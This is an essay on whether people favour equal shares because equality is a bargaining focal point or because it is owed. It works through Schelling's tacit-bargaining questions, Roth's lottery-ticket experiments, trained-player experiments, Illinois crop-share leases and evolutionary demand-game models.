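# Equal Division as a Negotiating Focal Point Rather Than a Principle of Justice

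## Two explanations for the appeal of equal shares

When people divide something that nobody has a special claim to, they tend to divide it equally. Two strangers who may keep 100 dollars if they can agree on a split will usually take 50 each. Similarly, if states accept a cap on their total greenhouse-gas emissions or on the total computation used to train AI models, one way to share it out is by population, so that each person counts the same.

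One explanation for the support equal divisions win is that people are entitled to equal shares, meaning they have a moral claim to them whether or not anyone needs to reach agreement. Another is that equality is a focal point, or Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to find it the obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each tries to go where the other will expect them to go, perhaps to the lost-and-found desk. The desk works as a meeting place because both think of it and both know that they do, even though neither has a right to be met there.

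The moral case for equal shares does not depend on the other side accepting it, but equal shares are useful as a focal point only while each party expects the other to settle on them. They may stop being useful once some other division looks just as obvious.

### Equal shares for persons or for parties

"Equal" is ambiguous when the parties are groups. Suppose two states share a cap of 100 units, and one has 90 million inhabitants and the other 10 million. Equal per-capita shares give them 90 and 10 units. Equal per-party shares, also called parity, give them 50 each, so each inhabitant of the small state gets nine times as much as an inhabitant of the large one. A third rule, grandfathering, divides the total in proportion to current use, so if the small state accounts for 70 per cent of use, it gets 70 units.

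The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) notes that a claim of equality is incomplete until one adds "in what respect". It also draws on Aristotle's distinction between numerical equality, the same quantity for each, and proportional equality, a quantity in proportion to what each is due. Per-capita shares are numerically equal among persons and proportional among states. This ambiguity doesn't arise when two people divide 100 dollars, because each party is one person, which is a reason for caution in applying results about pairs of people to treaties. Schelling observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something crudely simple. His examples include shares by population, but also equal shares, shares by national product and the shares from some earlier negotiation.

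### The demand game

The demand game models the coordination problem precisely. Two players claim shares *x* and *y* of a total *T* at the same time, without talking. If *x* + *y* ≤ *T*, each receives what they claimed; otherwise, neither receives anything. When Schelling put the game to an informal sample with $100 at stake, 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the same game in *Evolution of the Social Contract* with a chocolate cake, which the referee eats if the claims are incompatible. He remarks that everybody knows the right answer, but it is hard to say why it is right. The natural first explanation to try is self-interest. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of claims in which each is the best reply to the other. Any exact division, where *x* + *y* = *T* and both claims are positive, is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asks for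 more pushes the claims over the total and gets nothing, while a player who asks for less gets less.

Splits of 50–50, 67–33 and 99–1 are all equilibria. A selfish player should claim whatever the other leaves, so one who expects the other to claim 80 should claim 20. But self-interest alone doesn't determine how much the other will leave.

The players' identical positions are not quite enough to single out equal division. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that the game also has equilibria in which both players randomise, for instance between claiming 30 and claiming 70. A claim of 30 always succeeds, while a claim of 70 succeeds only against a claim of 30, so the two are equally good when each player claims 30 with probability 3/7. Both players then follow the same strategy, yet their claims clash about one time in three and they average 30 each. If they shared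 an expectation of equal division, they would get 50 each.

### The bargaining range

The demand game is a case of tacit bargaining, or bargaining without communication. Treaty negotiators talk, often for years, so it is less clear why they should need a focal point. Schelling's answer starts from the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement. If the first party can get *a* without a deal and the second can get *b*, the range contains every division that gives the first party more than *a* and less than *T* − *b*. At any point in the range, at least one party would have given up a little more to save the deal, and the other may well know this. Talking does not remove the difficulty, because each side's willingness to hold out depends on what it expects the other to accept.

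In Schelling's account, a conspicuous outcome ends the regress because a party can stop there without seeming ready to retreat further. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold firm, but if they fall back to 49, the other side will expect more concessions. Schelling adds that explicit bargaining against a deadline becomes tacit at the last moment, when there is no time left for a reply.

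However, a focal point can select only within the range. If one of the two people dividing 100 dollars can get 60 without a deal, she will refuse 50–50 no matter how obvious it is, and any agreement must give her more than 60. Likewise, a state that expects to do better with no treaty than with its per-capita share has no reason to sign, however simple the formula. An entitlement may well fall outside the range, in which case it describes what the state owes to others but doesn't help predict what the state will accept.

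### What it would mean for equality to be owed

Philosophers who defend equal shares usually defend only a presumption of equality, which holds that everyone should get the same unless relevant differences justify something else. Whoever wants unequal shares must supply the justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the reasons for unequal shares that philosophers usually accept, including need, existing rights, effort or sacrifice, and efficiency. In an interview, Isaiah Berlin described a related view, held by philosophers he respected, that we need a reason to treat similar people differently but not to treat them alike.

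This presumption makes the two explanations harder to tell apart than they first appear. Schelling wrote that a 50–50 split looks fair only because we lack data on the source of the money, the claimants' needs or any other basis for a claim. He meant to play down the split's apparent fairness, but a defender of the presumption would agree with him and add that an equal split really is fair when such data are missing.

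Stark (2018) argues in *The Presumption of Equality* that the usual arguments for the presumption fail. The most familiar one appeals to the equal moral worth of persons, but she objects that equal worth is compatible with many distributions, including a winner-take-all lottery with equal chances or a division that gives each person what they deserve. Skyrms's cake example raises a similar difficulty for impartial choice. If a fair coin will later decide who gets which piece, a person who cares only about the expected amount of cake has no reason to prefer 50–50 to 99–1. John Rawls reached the equal split by having the choosers guard against the worst outcome, but Skyrms doubts that they need to be so pessimistic.

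These objections concern whether equal shares are justified. To explain behaviour, the entitlement view requires only that people believe they owe each other equal shares and act on that belief. Experiments can test whether people think and act this way, but not whether the belief is true.

### Inequality aversion and self-interest

Inequality aversion is one motive that can produce equal splits. A person who has it prefers equal outcomes and will give up money to get them. In the standard model, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player's satisfaction equals the player's own payoff, minus *α* times any amount by which the other player has more, minus *β* times any amount by which the other player has less. A person with *β* above one half who alone decides how to divide money will split it equally. Each dollar kept beyond half widens the gap by two dollars, which lowers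 satisfaction by 2*β*, more than the dollar adds.

In the demand game, the same aversion to inequality narrows the bargaining range around equality, but the players still have to find a point inside it. If both players have *α* = 1, each would rather have no deal than accept less than a third of the total, but every exact division between one third and two thirds is still an equilibrium.

Self-interest is the other rival explanation. It cannot single out a division in the bare demand game, but it can once the game has more structure. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns making offers, and the total shrinks with each refusal. The proposer offers just enough that the other player gains nothing by waiting to propose. If each refusal shrinks the total by a tenth, the proposer's share *v* satisfies 1 − *v* = 0.9*v*, which is about 53 per cent. Rasmusen gets an exact 50–50 split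 from a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises both that player's share and the chance that talks collapse. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse, and so has less reason to be tough. The players in these models don't care about fairness or look for an obvious stopping place. Both models also predict when the split should become unequal, with the more impatient player getting less in Rubinstein's and the more risk-averse player getting less in Rasmusen's.

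Self-interest can also produce support for equality in a cruder way, when a party makes self-serving use of fairness by backing whichever principle favours its own side. A populous state gains from per-capita shares and a heavy user gains from grandfathering, and each can find a respectable argument for its preference.

### Five tests

A 50–50 split is weak evidence for any one of these motives, since all of them can lead to it. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, make this point about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Half is often the most common offer. This may be because half is focal, but the responder might also dislike inequality or resent an unkind offer, and the proposer might feel guilty about offering less or be following a social norm.

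Distinguishing the two explanations requires situations in which they lead to different behaviour. The table lists five questions and what each explanation predicts when it alone applies.

| Question | Focal point | Entitlement | Inequality aversion | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does equality survive when no agreement is needed? | No | Yes | Yes, if the aversion is strong | No |
| Does it shift when irrelevant details change? | Yes | No | No | No |
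| Does it yield when claims or needs are known? | Yes, if they make another division more obvious | Yes, if equality was only a presumption | No | Only if bargaining power changes too |
| Do people with no stake choose it? | Only when guessing what the parties will accept | Yes | Yes, if the taste extends to other people's shares | No reason to |
| Does support follow advantage? | No | No | No | Yes |

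The cleanest of these tests for focal points is to change irrelevant details. Isoni and colleagues distinguish focal points based on payoffs, such as an equal split, from those based on labels, such as an option's name or position on a screen. People may like equal payoffs for their own sake, but hardly anyone feels that way about labels, so if relabelling the options changes the outcome, the cause is probably people's expectations of each other.

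It can be hard to tell which details are irrelevant, though. In a 1992 experiment described by Isoni and colleagues, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden dealt cards to pairs of players, who could pool four aces to earn £10 and then had to make compatible claims on the money. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent claimed £5. When one held a single ace and the other held three, only about half claimed £5, and a third of the players with one ace claimed £2.50. The deal was pure luck, so in game theory the aces are only labels, and the shift supports the focal-point explanation. But players might also have thought that whoever brought three aces had contributed more and deserved more, in which case a claim to a larger share overrode equality.

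Evidence that parties support equal shares when they would gain from them also needs careful interpretation. Schelling thought that much of the skill in bargaining lies in setting the stage beforehand so that a favourable outcome becomes the prominent one. A state that campaigns for per-capita shares because it would gain from them may therefore be trying to create a focal point, and may succeed.

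Several of the explanations could be true at once. Schelling held that a fair result's power to draw attention when nothing else would settle the matter greatly reinforces its moral force. Moral beliefs can also shape expectations. If enough people believe that equal shares are owed, and everybody knows it, equality becomes the obvious proposal even for a negotiator who thinks the moral claim is nonsense. That negotiator would support equal shares while bargaining but drop them as soon as no agreement was needed.

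## Schelling's and Roth's experiments: dividing money, a tax bill and lottery tickets

Schelling asked people eight questions that they had to answer without communicating, including the $100 question, in which nearly everyone claimed $50. In several of the others, an equal division was impossible or had a strong alternative, so the answers show how people choose when equality alone doesn't determine the choice.

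In Schelling's simplest experiment, two players each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2, and if both choose tails, the amounts are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Heads favours A, but 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose it, as did 16 of the 22 in A's. In a similar question, players called A, B and C each wrote the three letters in some order, and if all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first got the most money. Thirty-three of 40 people wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 in C's position, who stood to get the least. Of the seven who chose another order, five put themselves lower than they would be in alphabetical order, which helped nobody because lists that didn't match earned nothing.

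The C players accepted the smallest prize because they expected the others to write ABC and to expect them to write it too, even though nobody thinks the alphabet makes A more deserving than C.

### A tax bill and a finder's reward

In the tax question, A has an income of $100 a year and B has $150, and together they must pay $25. Each writes down an amount to pay. If the two amounts reach $25, each pays what they wrote. If they fall short, each must pay the full $25. Schelling points out that this is equivalent to the $100 question, since each player could be seen as paying $25 and then dividing a $25 refund with the other. An equal split would have each paying $12.50, but seven of the ten people playing A and five of the six playing B chose $10 for A and $15 for B, a tenth of each income.

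Someone who believes that people should pay according to their means might also choose these figures, so the move away from equality fits a moral explanation as well as a focal one. But it's less clear why a moral explanation should lead to exactly $10 and $15. There are respectable arguments for a graduated tax, which would charge B more than $15, and for making the two incomes as equal as possible, which would have B pay the whole $25. Schelling argues that a single flat rate is obvious enough for two people to hit on without talking, whereas no particular graduated rate is.

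He also tried a version that included the players' family sizes, spending habits and other details. Most people at both income levels then went back to the equal split. This counts against the view that they had chosen 10 and 15 because it was fair, since the incomes had not changed and the new facts gave people more grounds for treating the two taxpayers differently. Schelling's explanation was that income no longer stood out among so many figures. A defender of the presumption of equality could reply that people who can't weigh many conflicting considerations reasonably fall back on equal shares. But then equality is a default for when better reasons are too hard to apply together, which is close to Schelling's view. He also noted that a party that dislikes the obvious division can, as a tactic, introduce more definitions and data until it stops being obvious.

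In the question about a finder's reward, nobody chose an equal split. A has lost $16 and B has found it. A offers a reward of $2 and B demands half. Under the house rules they lose the money unless they agree, and they must now write down their claims without further talk. Before they do, a respected mediator suggests to each of them that the owner get about two thirds, rounded to $11, and the finder $5. All eight owners and all seven finders claimed these amounts, even though an exact two thirds would have been $10.67. B had already asked for an equal split of $8 each, but an owner and a finder are not in similar positions, so they had little reason to expect each other to settle there.

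The mediator's reputation may have convinced some people that his figure was fair, and the question can't show whether they chose it for that reason or because it was a useful signal. Outside the questionnaire, a mediator's figure may make agreement harder. Dickinson and Hunnicutt, in *Nonbinding Recommendations*, explain that a recommendation can provide a focal point but can also reduce uncertainty about what will happen if the dispute goes on. In theory, less uncertainty makes risk-averse parties less eager to settle. Schelling's players had no such uncertainty, since they knew the house would keep the money if they failed to agree.

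Schelling's samples were small and informal, with between 15 and 45 answers to each question. In the heads-or-tails question, the choices of a randomly drawn A and B would match 58 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. A random pair from the tax question would both choose 10 and 15 just as often, although chance would hardly ever produce a match there.

### Why 50–50 looks fair

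The tax and reward questions fit Schelling's view that 50–50 looks fair only when people know of nothing that would show it to be unfair. He also gives the example of haggling over a ransom. If a kidnapper demands $100,000 and the family offers $20,000, they may well settle on $60,000, but nobody would call that a fair amount for a kidnapper to receive. Splitting the difference is useful to them because both sides will think of it and neither can easily justify stopping anywhere else.

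The ransom example shows that a division can be conspicuous without being fair. Fairness may still play a part in the $100 question, where an equal split is both conspicuous and fair, and Schelling accepted that the two reinforce each other. But he also suspected that the public's idea of a fair settlement often comes from the same need for a simple rule. If so, a focal point creates some of what looks like moral pressure on negotiators.

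Schelling used two kinds of evidence to get from these questions to real negotiations. The first is that actual bargains often end at round numbers, at the midpoint between two offers or at the terms of an earlier bargain. For example, a number of oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East quickly converged on 50–50 a few years after the Second World War. This pattern proves little by itself, since such outcomes might reflect bargaining power or ideas of fairness. The second is the questionnaires, which by themselves show that people can coordinate their expectations without talking, but not that people who can talk do anything similar. Schelling thought the two together made a strong case. He added that a conspicuous outcome probably has less pull when people can talk, and that they may find a different outcome conspicuous.

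In his lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, the economist Vincent Crawford (2013) considers two people who can exchange any offers and messages before a deadline, where neither loses anything by delaying until then. The outcome depends only on the smallest share each can be brought to accept by the deadline. If these two shares add up to more than the total, there is no deal, just as in the demand game. Talking may change what each player will accept, but they still need compatible expectations to reach a deal.

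### Equal tickets or equal money

A proper test of these ideas needs players who can talk, have real money at stake, and face more than one kind of equality. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an early attempt by Nydegger and Owen (1975), in which students bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and every pair chose 50 cents each. Another ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to the first player and two cents each to the second. An equal split of the chips would have given them 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead gave the first player 40 chips and the second 20, so that each had 40 cents, even though this reduced their combined earnings from 90 cents to 80.

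This contradicts the best-known theory of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950. In Nash's theory, rational players choose the agreement that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* is a player's utility from the agreement and *d* is that player's utility from no agreement. If utility is simply money, doubling the value of one player's chips doubles this product at every possible division, so the division that maximises it is still 30 chips each. A defender of Nash could object that utility may not be simply money, because people differ in how much they dislike risk and how much they value an extra dollar. The experimenters could not observe these differences.

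In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf avoided the problem by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player could win only their own prize. Someone with 70 tickets had a 70 per cent chance of winning it and otherwise got nothing. In the standard theory of choice under risk, one can set the utility of the prize at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, so 70 tickets have a utility of 0.7 for a player, whatever the prize is and however much the player dislikes risk. If one player gets a fraction *p* of the tickets, Nash's product is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Nash's theory therefore predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the size of the prizes and whatever the players know about them.

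In two of the games, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. With 50 tickets each, their expected winnings (the average over many draws) are about 63 cents and $1.88. To make expected winnings equal, the player with the smaller prize needs 75 tickets, because 75 per cent of $1.25 and 25 per cent of $3.75 are both about 94 cents. Both players could therefore ask for equality, one meaning equal tickets and the other equal expected winnings.

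The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged typed messages and proposals anonymously. When both prizes were $1 and neither player's share was limited, every agreement was for 50 tickets each. When the prizes differed, again with no limit, the player with the smaller prize got an average of 49 tickets if each player knew only their own prize, and 67 if both players knew both prizes. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, adds that agreements between players who knew both prizes tended to form two clusters, one at equal tickets and one at equal expected money.

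Roth first suspected that this had an ordinary strategic explanation, since players who know each other's prizes have more to say and so more ways to bargain. He and two colleagues tested the idea in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips, which each player later exchanged for money in private. In one condition, players knew the size of each other's chip prizes but not what the chips were worth. They could make all the same moves as players who knew the money prizes, with chips in place of money, but Crawford reports that they still agreed on roughly 50 tickets each. When players also knew what the chips were worth, agreements averaged about halfway between equal tickets and equal expected money. The experimenters' explanation was that a demand for equal chips carried much less weight than one for equal money, because money means something to people outside the laboratory and chips don't.

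### Who knew about the prizes

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied which players knew both prizes. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, and all players knew their own. Splitting the tickets equally gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. Giving 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player equalizes expected winnings at $4 each. In half of the pairs, the instructions made clear to both players who knew what. In the other half, players knew only that the other might or might not have been told both prizes. The table combines Roth's description of the agreements with failure rates from a set of Stanford lecture slides, *Nash Bargaining*.

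| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered (tickets for the $20 player) | Failure rate when both knew who knew what | Failure rate when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50 and 20 | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 50 and 20 | 17% | 26% |

Agreements clustered at equal expected money only when the $5 player, who would gain from that division, knew both prizes and so could ask for it. Whether the $20 player knew them made little difference to the terms.

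When only the $20 players knew both prizes, and the $5 players knew this, the $20 players were free to reveal their prizes but usually refused. According to Crawford, many $5 players said they suspected they were getting an unfair deal, but most of them settled for 50 tickets. He argues that this is inconsistent with the players simply trying to be fair, and that the $5 players settled because they did not want to risk getting nothing.

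It is weaker evidence against inequality aversion, because a $20 player who moderately disliked being ahead in expected winnings would also have kept quiet. Giving up one ticket costs that player 20 cents and narrows the gap by 25 cents, so in Fehr and Schmidt's model it is worthwhile only if *β* is above 0.8.

Failure was most common, at 33 per cent, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither knew what the other had been told. Roth explains that the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was only $5, while the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was real or a bargaining ploy. When players did not know what the other knew, the $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms by asking for equal money, but they failed to agree more often, so their average winnings were about what they would have been without the information.

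### Roth's explanation and its critics

Roth (1985) drew these experiments together in *Toward a Focal-Point Theory of Bargaining*. He suggested that bargainers look for an opening position they have some special reason to hold, and that these positions then serve as focal points for the rest of the negotiation. He added a simple model in which two focal points compete and the players sometimes fail to coordinate on either.

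A version of the model based on the demand game shows how this produces failures. The $20 player claims either 50 tickets or 20, and the $5 player claims either 80 or 50. If each insists on the equality that favours them, the claims total 130 and there is no deal. In one equilibrium both players randomise, with the $5 player insisting three times in five and the $20 player three times in eight. A $20 player who claims 50 tickets then gets them two times in five, which averages 20 tickets, the same as claiming 20. A $5 player who claims 80 gets them five times in eight, which averages 50, the same as claiming 50. Both players insist in 22.5 per cent of games. In the experiments, 17 and 26 per cent of games ended without a deal when both players knew both prizes. The $5 player's average of 50 tickets also fits the finding that asking for equal money brought no overall gain.

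In this version, failure becomes more likely as the two focal points move apart. If the larger prize were $45, equal money would require giving 10 tickets to the player with that prize and 90 to the other, and the failure rate would rise to 36 per cent. But the model does not explain why players fail when only one equality is available, and pairs in which neither player knew both prizes still failed 8 to 14 per cent of the time. Crawford notes that a larger experiment, published by Roth and colleagues in 1988, showed that the model does not fully explain how failure rates vary between situations.

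The model also leaves out compromises. Roth and Malouf had pairs of players divide chips that both knew were worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. Of the 41 agreements that divided all the chips, 37 were at or between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, found the same tendency to settle between competing focal points. They suggest that focal points work by shaping bargainers' expectations about each other's social preferences, meaning how much each cares about the other's share. On this account, an appeal to equal money succeeds because the other side believes the person making it would resent getting less.

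Inequality aversion is a serious rival to Schelling's explanation because it accounts for much of the same evidence. People can only dislike a gap in money if they know about it, which would explain why the $5 player's information mattered so much and why information about chips did not. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a $5 player who knows both prizes and has *α* above one third would prefer no deal to 50 tickets, because the expected $2.50 comes with a gap of $7.50. Selfish players who follow Nash's theory would still choose equal tickets, so a mixture of the two types could produce both clusters. Some negotiations would fail if players couldn't tell which type they were facing. Isoni and colleagues apply their warning about the ultimatum game to these experiments too.

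The lottery-ticket experiments are harder to reconcile with a shared belief that equal shares are owed. If both players had believed they were owed equal amounts of money, the $20 players who knew both prizes would have revealed them. If both had believed they were owed equal numbers of tickets, the $5 players would have had no reason to ask for more than 50. The players may have had sincere moral views, but they didn't share a view of what should be equal.

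### When two equalities compete

When two different divisions can both be called equal, calling a proposal equal doesn't give the other side a reason to prefer it. Crawford summarises the results as a ranking in which players used equal money if they had enough shared information to work it out, then equal tickets, and equal chips last. Yet some pairs agreed on equal tickets even when both players knew the prizes, and others failed to agree at all. Like the income figures in Schelling's tax question, the information about prizes made a new division available without ruling out the old one.

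Two states that share a cap face a similar choice. Equal per-party shares favour the less populous state and equal per-capita shares favour the more populous one, so each can propose an equal division that favours itself. But unlike the $20 player, the smaller state can't keep the relevant facts to itself, because anyone can look up the populations. The closest experiment is therefore the one in which both players knew both prizes. Agreements there clustered around the two kinds of equality, with some compromises in between, and about a fifth of pairs got nothing. That rate comes from students with a few minutes and a few dollars at stake, so it shouldn't be used to predict how often treaty talks will fail. But the result does suggest that a state proposing equal per-capita shares needs the other side to have some further reason to expect it to insist on equal shares for people rather than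 for states.

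## How a customary division comes to be called fair: trained players and Illinois farm leases

The players in Roth's experiments may have arrived with ideas of fairness that shaped what they asked for. But people might also learn from experience which division is usual and then come to regard it as fair. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) reports evidence of this from 252 University of Michigan students, who played a demand game in 21 groups of 12.

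Each student played many rounds with changing partners, sometimes as player I and sometimes as player II. As in Roth's experiments, they claimed lottery tickets, here for a prize of $10. Player I could get up to 10 tickets in a round and player II only up to 5, and the two amounts didn't have to add up to a fixed total. An equal division gave each player 4.1 tickets, but if player II accepted 0.7 fewer, player I could have 2.7 more.

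Theories of bargaining recommend different divisions in such a game, and the experimenters trained groups on four of these divisions. Each student first played ten practice games against computer opponents whose claims gradually approached one of the four. The students then played 40 games with each other, while a screen showed the latest claims of all their possible opponents. In 16 of the groups, the screen also showed how many tickets a claim would earn on average against those opponents. The table gives the results for these 16 groups, with player I's tickets first.

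| Division used in training | Tickets | Groups | Typical claims when real play began | Typical claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 4.1 and 4.1 | 5 | 4.8 and 3.8 | 6.7 and 3.5 |
| In proportion to the most each could get | 6.8 and 3.4 | 3 | 6.5 and 3.3 | 7.6 and 3.2 |
| Largest product (Nash's theory) | 8.4 and 2.9 | 3 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 8.3 and 3.0 |
| Largest total (the utilitarian division) | 9.9 and 2.1 | 5 | 9.0 and 2.3 | 8.5 and 2.8 |

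The groups began close to the division they had practised, though the utilitarian one was hard to teach. Those trained on the equal or the utilitarian division then moved away from it. When a pair of claims was near the limit of what was possible, the computer accepted it only some of the time, so a small change in a claim could raise or lower a player's average winnings. When the claims were 4.7 and 3.8, for example, player I could gain more than 0.7 of a ticket by changing the claim. Apart from cases in which both players asked for far too much, the game had only 12 exact equilibria, ranging from 6.3 and 3.6 to 9.3 and 2.5. By the end, a player could typically gain about a third of a cent by changing a claim.

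### What the trained players called fair

After the last game, the students marked on the screen the amount they felt was fair for each player. Their answers were close to their own group's final claims. One group trained on equal amounts finished at 6.9 and 3.45, and its median answers were 7.1 and 3.4. A group trained on the utilitarian division finished at 9.3 and 2.5 and gave 9.0 and 2.35 as fair. Across the 21 groups, each extra ticket in player I's final claim was associated with one extra ticket in the amount called fair, and the final claims accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the answers. No group's typical answer was equal amounts, and the nearest was 5.55 and 3.65.

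This counts against the idea that a shared ideal of fairness determined how the students played, because a few minutes with computer opponents changed both their play and their ideal. However, the relationship between play and ideal was much weaker for individuals, whose own final claims accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in what they called fair. People in the same group still disagreed about what was fair, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

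Because players changed roles, the result is also weaker evidence against a belief in equal shares than it appears. Everyone was player I about half the time, so even if each round was divided unequally, everyone received roughly the same over the session. A student who thought people should end up equal had no reason to insist on 4.1 tickets each in every round. The utilitarian division would have been better for everybody, since a player earned 12 tickets from one round in each role, compared with 8.2 under the equal division. Yet the groups trained on the utilitarian division did not keep to it, which suggests that players were responding to what they could gain in the next round.

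It is also unclear how much the students meant by "fair". Only 89 of the 252 chose playing fair when asked whether people ought to "play fair" in this sort of situation or could use whatever bargaining power they had. The others could call a division fair without thinking that anyone had a duty to respect it. The students answered immediately after 40 rounds of practice, so some may just have reported what had become normal.

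Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that their display may have made it obvious to adjust to other people's claims. For the remaining five groups, which they trained on equal amounts, they removed the indicator of average winnings. These groups also drifted away from equal division, to about 7.3 and 3.3. This only partly addresses the concern, because the students could still see each other's latest claims. The experiment shows how easily people can pick up a standard of fairness in an unfamiliar game, but it is weaker evidence about standards they have followed for years.

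### Crop shares in Illinois

Farm leases are a better place to look for long-standing customs. In a crop-sharing lease, a tenant farms a landlord's land and gives the landlord a share of the harvest as rent. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined 935 such leases from a 1995 survey in Illinois. Landlord and tenant could in principle agree on any percentage, and on a different one for each crop. Almost all the leases used the same share for every crop, nearly always a simple fraction in halves, thirds or fifths. About four in five gave the tenant half.

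In northern Illinois, 95 per cent of leases divided the crop equally. In the south, only 14 per cent did, while 31 per cent gave the tenant three fifths and 54 per cent gave the tenant two thirds. These customs partly follow economic conditions, because the southern soil is poorer on average and tenants there need a larger fraction to earn as much from the same work.

Within each region, though, the shares hardly varied with soil quality. The best farms in a county were often nearly twice as productive per acre as the worst, yet both used the same fractions. A tenant who gets half of a $200 crop earns twice as much as one who gets half of a $100 crop, even if both do the same work. Most southern tenants also got a larger share than northern tenants on soil of the same quality. Differences in wages can't explain this, because average wages were lower in the south.

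Other terms of the lease do not seem to make up fully for these differences. Southern tenants did bear more of some costs, and of 89 tenants who received two thirds of the corn, 85 paid for all the seed. But Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, used financial records from over 6,000 Illinois farms and found that tenants on better land kept a sizeable part of the extra income, even after she allowed for other inputs and the quality of their labour. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck argue that simple fractions are the best terms available because the most productive tenants get the most productive land, but Burke did not find that kind of matching in the records.

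Neither a belief that landlord and tenant deserve equal shares nor a belief that tenants on poor soil deserve more predicts the Illinois pattern, in which shares are uniform within a region and change suddenly between regions. The first belief could explain the half-shares in the north, but it should apply in the south too. The second should lead to different shares on good and poor farms in the same county. Young and Burke make a weaker argument against the first belief, which is that Illinois farmers would have to be more traditional than farmers in West Bengal, where about 67 per cent of leases in the 1970s used halves. This assumes that fairness matters less in commercial economies, which isn't obvious.

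An explanation based on custom does predict this. In Young and Burke's model, a landlord is more likely to offer terms that earn more money, use a prominent fraction and match what the neighbours do. In a simplified version, the pattern most likely to prevail in the long run is the one that maximises *R* + *γC*, where *R* is the landlords' total income, *C* is the number of neighbouring pairs of farms with the same terms, and *γ* is the strength of the pressure to conform.

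They illustrate it with an imaginary state whose northern farms have good or medium soil and whose southern farms have medium or poor soil. An acre yields $85, $70 or $60 depending on the soil, and tenants won't work for less than $32. If shares come in tenths and *γ* is zero, landlords offer tenants 40 per cent of the crop on good soil, 50 on medium and 60 on poor. With enough conformity, the whole north settles on 50 per cent and the whole south on 60. Even stronger conformity doesn't produce one share for the whole state. That share would have to be at least 60 per cent, because half of $60 is too little for a southern tenant. Northern landlords would then lose another tenth of the crop, whereas keeping two customs only causes mismatches along the border.

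All the tenths are equally prominent in this example, so the northern farmers arrive at 50 per cent without any preference for equality. The survey located farms only by county, so the researchers could not directly estimate neighbours' influence. It also recorded lease terms but not opinions of them, so the claim that farmers regard the local share as fair is an inference, though the Michigan experiment makes it more plausible.

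### How equal demands spread

The Illinois model explains how a custom persists, but not why so many customs are equal divisions. Skyrms addresses this question with an evolutionary model of the demand game, in which people copy demands that have done well. Suppose each person always demands one third, one half or two thirds of the total. The table shows what a person gets with each kind of partner.

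| Own demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

People meet at random. In each generation, the share of people making a given demand is multiplied by the ratio of their average payoff to everyone's. Suppose that 30 per cent of people demand a third, 50 per cent demand half and 20 per cent demand two thirds. Those who demand half succeed with 80 per cent of partners and average 0.4. Those who demand a third average 0.33, those who demand two thirds average 0.2, and the average for everyone is 0.34. In the next generation, the share demanding half rises to 50 × 0.4/0.34, or about 59 per cent. It keeps rising until everyone demands half.

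But a population doesn't reach equal division from every starting point. If 45 per cent of players demand a third, 10 per cent half and 45 per cent two thirds, they average 0.33, 0.275 and 0.30 respectively. Demanding half yields the least, so it dies out. The population ends up split evenly between players who demand a third and players who demand two thirds, and everyone averages a third. Everyone would be better off if they all demanded half, but the first player to do so would average only a quarter, because the demand succeeds only against players who demand a third.

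In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) report how often this trap matters in simulations of people dividing ten dimes. Equal division took over in 62 per cent of 100,000 runs with random starting points. In another 27 per cent, the population became a mixture of people demanding four dimes and people demanding six.

Occasional mistakes or experiments can free a population from the trap. In the three-demand game, half becomes the best demand once fewer than a third of people demand two thirds, so the population can escape if just over a sixth of it switches from two thirds to one half at the same time. Leaving the equal state takes a simultaneous switch by at least a third of the population, which is far less likely. Young proved that, as experiments become rarer, the proportion of time a population spends at equal division approaches one. But the wait could be extremely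 long. Alexander and Skyrms point out that in a population of 10,000 stuck at four and six dimes, 1,334 people demanding six would have to try five simultaneously.

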